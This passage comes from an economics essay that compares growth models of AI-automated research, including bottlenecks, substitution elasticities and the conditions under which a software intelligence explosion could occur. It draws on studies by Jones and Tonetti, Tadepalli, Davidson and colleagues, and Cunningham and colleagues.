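Growth stays steady in every row, although people are always a bottleneck. Growth also no longer requires a growing population. In the main example, if the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, ideas would still grow by (4 − 1)/3 = 1% a year.

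These figures hold only if machines remain plentiful. In the main example, machine input to research has to grow faster than effective human effort, which grows by 5% a year. Aghion and colleagues note that their model meets this condition if φ is above zero. It does not if φ is −2, because their machines never improve and their number grows only as fast as the economy, which would be 2.67% a year. Machines would then become the scarce input, and ideas would grow by 0.5% a year. For ideas to grow by 1.67%, each machine would also have to become at least 2.3% more productive every year. Chips have improved much faster than that, but it is less clear that animal cages, telescopes and pilot plants have.

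Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people in US private business fell roughly steadily, from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. With σ = 0.1 instead of their usual 0.3, the figure is 57%.

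### When machines do everything

If the human share reaches zero, machines alone determine research effort. Aghion and colleagues describe two kinds of growth explosion that might follow. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date, while in the more extreme kind, income becomes infinite in finite time.

Automating all of research produces the stricter kind of explosion if φ is above zero, but this can take a long time. In a simplified version of the model, where the number of machines rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, the explosion comes after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years. If the stock of ideas initially grows by 2% a year, the explosion takes 100 years when φ is 1/2 and 500 years when φ is 0.1.

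If φ is −2, automating research alone leads to growth of only 0.5% a year, because an economy that still needs people to make goods can't build machines fast enough to offset how much harder ideas become to find. But if machines also make all the goods, including more machines, the same equations produce explosive growth even at φ = −2. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research and development would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

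Aghion and colleagues also give reasons why growth might not explode even with complete automation. AI could make ideas somewhat easier to find, because it can absorb far more existing knowledge than one person can, but it cannot change how many good ideas are left. Physical laws may be the tightest limit. Computers became about 10^11 times as fast between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved modestly and are approaching thermodynamic limits. If an economy needs both computation and energy, progress in energy will eventually matter more than progress in computation.

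Their last objection concerns incentives. If each invention makes the previous one obsolete almost immediately, a company has little time to earn back what it spent. In a version of their model where machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second, making the first step instant removes the reward for the second, and innovation slows down. This objection applies only if people still do part of the work and companies, rather than governments, pay for it.

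### Letting new ideas drive automation

In the examples so far, the pace of automation is an assumption, but Jones and Tonetti make it depend on progress. In their model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines are worth using for more tasks. This raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for the search for more ideas. They set σ to 0.3 and φ to −2, and run the model with two estimates of how fast machines improve, one from US private business as a whole and the other from the computer industry.

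| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in machine productivity, minus growth in human productivity | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run, if the human share shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

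In the private-business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at its initial rate. The simulations start in 2020, when income per person was growing at around 2% a year, not 4.2%. So 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines throughout the economy begin to improve like computers.

Jones and Tonetti also consider three possibilities for the last tasks: people keep 3% of tasks for ever, people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually take over everything. In the private-business version, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. In the computer version, the choice matters within decades, because growth still explodes if people's share keeps shrinking, but not if it stays at 3%.

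That last result differs from the steady growth that Aghion and colleagues found with a shrinking human share. They fixed the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model this fraction rises as ideas accumulate. Whether it rises fast enough for an explosion depends on a measure of increasing returns, Φ (capital phi):

Φ = [p + m × s/(1 − s)] / (1 − φ)

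Here p and m are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. The factor s/(1 − s) allows for the extra machines that higher output pays for. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, and if Φ is above 1, growth explodes.

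In both versions, p is 0.5 and s settles at a little over 36%, which makes s/(1 − s) about 0.57. For private business, m is 4.13, so Φ is (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57)/3, or 0.95. With 1% population growth, long-run growth is then 19% a year. For the computer industry, m is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

A Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1 that a small error would change the outcome. If m were 4.4 instead of 4.13, growth would eventually explode in the private-business version too. The model is therefore weak evidence on whether growth will explode if automation continues at its past pace. It is stronger evidence that growth would accelerate slowly. Even in the computer version, where Φ is far above 1, the explosion takes about 40 years, a delay that Jones and Tonetti attribute to the weak links.

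Some of the modest acceleration in the private-business version may not come from automation. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti need an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percentage points a year, which they assume fades slowly to zero. Removing the drag completely would directly add 0.6 points to annual growth, slightly more than the whole increase from 2% to 2.5%.

### How far to trust the simulation

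The estimates of past automation come from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list tasks that had been essential to an industry throughout the period, then to estimate what fraction of each was automated in various years. They call this their "heroic measurement". Their published prompt for car manufacturing includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that have automated a task, apparently left over from the agriculture prompt.

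The results are sensitive to ChatGPT's answers about the pace of automation. If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and human productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 in private business, and from 9.5 to 2.0 in the computer industry. Both simulations use the higher figures. Jones and Tonetti also describe their March 2026 draft as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

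A more basic limitation for studying research bottlenecks is that the model produces ideas from ordinary output. A dollar spent on research pays for the same mix of tasks as a dollar spent on anything else, so research in the model is always exactly as automated as the rest of the economy and cannot have a bottleneck of its own. If AI automates research faster than nursing and construction, the model probably understates how fast growth accelerates. If animal experiments and clinical trials slow research while factories and offices automate, the model overstates it. Benjamin Jones warns of "double bottlenecks", in which slow tasks hold back both the discovery of ideas and their use.

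### Multiplying thinking and experiments

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a far more dramatic forecast with a formula that contains no weak links:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × Z^(−2.4)

S is total research effort, Z is the level of technology and α sets the scale. The exponent on Z corresponds to φ = −1.4, so ideas become harder to find here too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold because AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches human research effort.

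This calculation treats AI thinking as a substitute for all research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that research also needs physical labour, equipment and experiments that take time, and that additional thinking becomes less useful if these do not keep up. They argue qualitatively that these limits would still allow a century's worth of progress in a decade.

With physical inputs added to the formula, the result depends heavily on σ. Suppose thinking and physical inputs matter equally at the start, thinking grows fivefold a year, and physical inputs grow by 4% a year, about as fast as the number of researchers has grown. The table shows the progress a decade would then bring, measured in years of growth at the usual 1.25% a year.

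| How thinking combines with physical inputs | Years of usual progress in one decade |
| --- | --- |
| Only thinking matters | 280 |
| Product, σ = 1 | 107 |
| σ = 0.8 | 34 |
| σ = 1/2 | 15 |
| σ = 0.3 | 12 |

The first row is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's result of more than 300 years. If the two inputs multiply (σ = 1), there is no cap on research effort and their claim of a century of progress in a decade still holds, but only just. With the σ of 1/2 that Benjamin Jones uses, the decade brings 15 years of progress, only five more than without AI. The rows from σ = 1 to σ = 0.3 share every other assumption, including how hard ideas are to find, so σ alone can account for most of the difference between the two forecasts. The evidence on σ is too weak to exclude either 1/2 or a value close to 1.

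The result also depends on the weight of thinking in research and the growth of physical inputs. If σ is 1, the decade brings 58 years of progress when thinking has a weight of one third and 162 years when it has a weight of two thirds. If σ is 1/2, the weight matters much less than the growth of physical inputs. If laboratories, robots and technicians doubled in number every year, a decade would bring about 97 years of progress even with σ at 1/2. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect AI to lead to explosive industrial growth, so someone who accepts a low σ could still reach their conclusion, but would have to show that factories can build laboratories that quickly.

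They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields do not limit it. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth. This argument is reasonable for counting discoveries but less convincing for economic growth, because a proof or an algorithm raises incomes only where somebody can use it, and Jones and Tonetti's low σ implies that faster progress in a few areas soon adds little to total output.

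The same assumption determines whether an explosion requires complete automation. Aghion and colleagues show that when tasks multiply (σ = 1), income can become infinite in finite time while people still do some of the work. Suppose machines do the same share of tasks in research as in making goods, population is constant, and doubling the stock of ideas doubles the output of a given set of workers and machines. If φ is −2, an explosion occurs if machines do more than three quarters of the tasks. If φ is 1/2, the threshold is one third. With σ below 1, no fixed share short of 100% is enough.

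If σ were above 1, researchers would not be necessary, and accumulating equipment could make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Economies have accumulated equipment for centuries without this happening, which gives Aghion and colleagues a reason to prefer a σ below 1. This history makes a σ well above 1 look unlikely for research as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence against a σ of exactly 1 or slightly below 1.

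### A sceptical case without weak links

There are reasons besides a low σ to doubt that growth will explode. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, conclude that an explosion is not imminent, even though their main model multiplies AI and researchers. They divide knowledge into AI algorithms and everything else. Better algorithms make researchers in other fields more productive, and advances in other fields help the people who develop algorithms.

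The model uses US estimates in which new ideas outside AI become harder to find much faster than new algorithms do. The difficulty parameter is 3.1 for ideas outside AI and 0.4 for algorithms, where a higher number means that growth slows more as knowledge accumulates. The model also assumes that some research is duplicated, so doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Under these assumptions, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at 1.6% a year for ordinary knowledge and 5.2% for AI knowledge. There can be a burst of faster growth before then, but in one simulation it lasts only about ten years.

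This growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Almeida and colleagues calculate that if the number falls by 1% a year, ordinary knowledge eventually shrinks by 1.6% a year and AI knowledge by 5.2%. Those negative rates cannot be right, because the model's formulas only add ideas, so growth can fall to zero but not below it. Even with growth at zero, AI does not make up for the loss of researchers, whereas it does when machines keep taking over 2% of human research tasks a year. The difference is that AI in this model helps researchers but never replaces them.

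The conclusion also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Growth in the model settles to a steady rate as long as the product of the two difficulty parameters, 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24, exceeds the product of the two exponents on research effort, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Halving the difficulty of improving algorithms from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the first product to 0.62, below 0.64, and growth would explode. Even without an explosion, removing the duplication (raising both exponents from 0.8 to 1) would increase long-run growth in ordinary knowledge from 1.6% to 5.8% a year. Almeida and colleagues call the combinations of values that produce an explosion very specific and perhaps unlikely, but one of them is not far from the values they start with.

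Estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find also conflict. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Bloom and colleagues that puts φ for the US economy at −2.1, and a 2023 study by Klüppel and Knott that puts it between 1.02 and 1.24. A φ above 1 would mean that a fixed research effort yields ever faster growth. That is hard to reconcile with a century in which research effort rose greatly and US growth stayed near 2%. Klüppel and Knott, however, attribute the lack of acceleration to how companies organise research.

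MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that ideas are getting much harder to find, and their formula, like the one Almeida and colleagues use, has no weak links. The two papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because they assume different sources of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it comes from AI systems whose total output of thinking grows at least fivefold a year, while Almeida and colleagues assume it comes from a human workforce that grows by 1% a year and has steadily better software. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends on AI that can do the research itself, and on either a high enough σ or fast enough growth in the supply of laboratories for all that thinking to be useful.

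## Whether AI research can accelerate itself past its bottlenecks

Laboratories and factories take time to build, but a better algorithm can run on every chip a company owns as soon as it is ready. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms, can therefore run without any new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives an example of a feedback loop in an older technology, in which better chips run better tools for designing chips. That loop never set off an explosion, so whether a loop does so depends on how strong it is.

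### The basic condition

Algorithms double in quality when they need half as much computing for the same result. If AI does all the research, a doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Because the number of researchers also doubles each time, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead requires 2.5 times as much research, the first three take 12, 15 and 19 months, and progress slows.

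In the idea production function, research effort R is now proportional to the quality of algorithms, Z, so the growth rate of Z is proportional to Z^(λ + φ − 1). This rate rises over time if the return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), is above 1. With λ = 1, r is the number of times quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the first example r is 1.7, and in the second it is 0.76.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithm quality by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that quality has probably grown faster than effort, which would make r greater than 1. Tadepalli lists other central estimates, from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and most of their error ranges include 1.

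An r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if machines do every research task. When σ is below 1, a fixed human share of tasks caps research effort, so the loop can keep accelerating only if that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

### More research per chip and fewer human tasks

One of the main results of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is how fast the human share has to shrink. In Tadepalli's model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips share the research tasks. Better AI technology raises both efficiency, the amount of research a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability, the share of tasks AI can perform.

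The table shows total research effort under the model for a company with 100 researchers and σ = 1/2, scaled so that the researchers alone would supply 100.

| AI labour, in researcher equivalents | AI can do half of the tasks | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 396 | 5,263 | 9,100 |
| 90,000 | 400 | 9,174 | 84,104 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

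If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by just 11%, because the human tasks limit it. But if a company has only 900 AI researchers, extending AI from 90% to 99% of tasks does not increase research effort, because the chips have to cover more tasks and research effort cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. Tadepalli compares greater efficiency to population growth among AI researchers.

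A sustained acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1:

efficiency return = growth of research per chip / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by human tasks to more than double each time research effort doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1/2, the ceiling doubles when the share of tasks done by humans falls by 29%. If tasks are strict complements (σ = 0), that share has to halve. A low σ therefore makes an explosion harder but does not rule it out.

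### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. That puts the efficiency return at 1.07, so a 7% error in either growth rate would be enough to change the conclusion about whether AI research can accelerate itself.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the capability return from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips could not provide. Tadepalli then fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Using σ = 0.61,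 a value from an Epoch AI growth model, Tadepalli calculates a capability return of 3.45.

An explosion happens at these central values, but it happens in only 49% of the simulations because the inputs are so uncertain. The efficiency return is above 1 in 56% of the simulations, and the capability return is above 1 in 85%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only draw from the range of published estimates. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grows fastest.

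The central value for the efficiency return combines four estimates that differ widely. One of them includes only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, with growth of 9% a year. Without that estimate, the efficiency return would be about 1.26.

By contrast, σ accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty. Even with σ at zero, the capability return would be 1.35. The growth models in which σ determines almost everything hold the human share fixed or let it shrink at a given pace, but here it shrinks indefinitely, in step with AI progress. If it stopped at 1%, the capability return would fall to zero at any σ below 1.

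The evidence that the human share will keep shrinking is weak. The curve for long tasks rests on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. The method also assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. But an experienced researcher may see within ten minutes that a project is hopeless, and AI may be unable to make that judgement. METR's tasks don't test this kind of judgement because they have clear goals and automatic scoring. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied handled days of engineering but chose weak tests.

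The largest omission from Tadepalli's model is experimental compute. The model's chips only run AI researchers, not the experiments those researchers need. Tadepalli describes the result as a theory of what AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a full account of computing. Even if both returns were well above 1, a fixed supply of experiments could still cap the pace of research, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ support opposite conclusions about whether it would.

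Experimental compute has also been growing faster than staff, so if it counts as research effort, past progress took more effort. Tadepalli's highest growth rate for research effort, about 3.2-fold a year, includes experimental compute. At that rate the efficiency return falls to 0.80, and the explosion no longer happens.

### Fields that speed one another up

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months, but over several years a company can buy more chips, and AI can help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field raises research productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research.

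Two fields can produce an explosion together even if neither could alone. Suppose that making software 1% better raises the rate of software discoveries by 0.7%, and that the corresponding figure for chips is 0.4%. Both figures are below 1%, so progress in each field would slow down on its own. Now suppose that 1% better software also speeds up chip research by 0.5%, and that 1% better chips do the same for software research. Growth accelerates if the product of these two cross-field effects is larger than the product of the two fields' shortfalls from 1%. The effects multiply to 0.25, while the shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.6 multiply to 0.18, so growth accelerates. If each cross-field effect were only 0.4%, their product would be 0.16 and growth would eventually slow. Almeida and colleagues use a test of the same form for AI and ordinary knowledge.

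With more than two fields, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these effects, which measures the combined strength of the loops, must exceed 1. The money loop enters the table in the same way, because better technology raises output, which provides the money for chips and researchers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money, with growth exploding if a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

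Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, or infinite output, within six years.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI software already improves. For a single loop, the time to an explosion is 1/((E − 1) × g), where g is the starting growth rate and E is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when technology improves by 1%. If software triples in quality each year and E is 1.15, the explosion comes after about six years. With the same E, an economy that grows by 2% a year would take more than 300 years. This formula is much simpler than the simulation, but it shows why a loop only slightly above the threshold can produce such an early date.

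The six years also start when software research is fully automated. The simulation therefore does not estimate how long the last human tasks in AI research will take to automate, which is the main delay in Jones and Tonetti's model. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. That condition is hard to meet outside software, where automation would have to spread well beyond the initial 5% if σ is below 1.

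Turning money into computing power also takes time. A company can raise funds for a data centre in weeks, but it still has to find land, electricity and chips. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the loop inside AI research, so their calibration focuses on the AI research loop.

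### Two paths from better algorithms to the next improvement

In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. Directly, they make the next improvement easier or harder to find, which is the effect that φ measures. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Acceleration sustains itself if

φ + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on the rate of improvement) > 1

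Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If φ is 0.2, for example, the path through capability has to contribute more than 0.8.

Shortages weaken this path at different points. More capable AI adds less to the rate of improvement if people still have to supply research taste, if experiments are scarce, or if there are too few chips to run the AI researchers. Better algorithms no longer make AI much more capable if good training data or computing power for training runs out. The total can therefore fall below 1 next year even if it is above 1 today.

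Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process needed no computing at all, training would only become twice as efficient. A spurt can also end because a method nears its natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

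Some evidence suggests that agents run out of easy improvements. METR had them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell also proposes for experiments. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas spending on people kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about how soon such a limit usually appears.

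A fixed supply of computing might also keep many algorithmic improvements from helping. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that finds an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. AI working with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods suited to small runs, as university researchers already do.

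### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. To test whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, they multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithm quality and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which is about 6.5. The third is how much an extra point on the index adds to research productivity, which must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for acceleration to sustain itself.

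They estimate the actual figure at 9% by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about 12-fold.

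The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain in total research effort, so the loop's true strength may be below 9%. But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list one recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only tripled, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of the loop's strength. In a note on the paper, METR calls the calibration very loose and a first draft.

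An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, productivity grew by 5% a point at first and 12% a point later. Cunningham and colleagues believe the returns are increasing. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months. That is good evidence that OpenAI finds AI more useful, but such a rise also means more effort goes into each improvement, which lowers the estimated return to research unless progress speeds up.

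Their conclusion is compatible with Tadepalli's, because a company could be below the threshold today and still be on course to cross it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually do so if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent pace.

| | Tadepalli | Davidson and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
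| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is automated | A growing share of AI research, never all of it | All software research and 5% of other sectors | Part of AI research, as AI becomes more capable |
| What stays scarce | Human researchers and chips; experiments are left out | Human labour outside software | Labour, experiments, chips or data, depending on the version |
| σ | 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83 | Below 1 when bottlenecks are included | Not fixed; low substitutability weakens the loop over time |
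| Condition for an explosion or sustained acceleration | Efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | Combined loops strong enough to overcome diminishing returns | Total effect of better algorithms on the rate of improvement above 1 |
| Verdict | Both hold in 49% of simulations | Singularity within six years | Not yet strong enough, but apparently strengthening |

None of the three models sets a minimum time for a doubling, however large the research effort, so they leave out Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

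### Large accelerations that end

If the condition fails, AI can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose software has been tripling in quality each year, and AI then takes over all research and immediately supplies ten times as much effort as people did. Suppose also that the stock of chips stays fixed and that research effort then grows in proportion to software quality. The next table shows how much progress each following year brings, in years of progress at the old pace.

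| Return to research, r | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | infinite after 7 months | | | | |
| 1.2, but effort cannot exceed 100 times the human level | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With r at 0.8 there is no explosion, but the first year brings almost five years of progress and the first three years bring eight. The sudden tenfold increase in effort causes the jump, and the feedback loop prolongs it. Progress later falls below the old pace because that pace relied on companies adding staff and chips every year, which the example rules out.

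In the last row, people keep 10% of the tasks and σ is 1/2. The loop is strong enough to explode at first, but research effort reaches its ceiling after about two months. Progress in the first year is the same as in the row for r = 0.8, so one fast year would not reveal whether an explosion was under way.

The size of the initial jump in research effort matters as much as r. If AI takes over research gradually, the extra effort is spread over several years while ideas are already getting harder to find, so less progress happens in any single year. If AI immediately supplies a hundred times the human research effort rather than ten times, even a weak feedback loop could produce more than a decade of progress in the first year.

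*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop as a series of development cycles, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. If the paper's measure of feedback is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades from one cycle to the next, but the effects still add up. For example, if each improvement leads to another 0.8 times as large, the total is five times the original improvement. If each company's improvements also help its competitors, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold of 1 even though no company does so alone.

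Even above the threshold, the time it takes to build and test a new model limits how fast software can improve. If this takes three months, there can be only four generations a year, however much research effort is available. If each generation is at most three times as good as the last, software can improve at most 81-fold in a year, compared with threefold at the old pace. The acceleration can later end if research problems become harder.

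The philosopher Toby Ord also distinguishes explosive growth in AI's abilities from growth that is important but not explosive. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters considered a case of the milder kind. They estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, at 8%. The survey came before most of the recent rise in AI's use for research, and a threefold acceleration is smaller than several of those in the table above.
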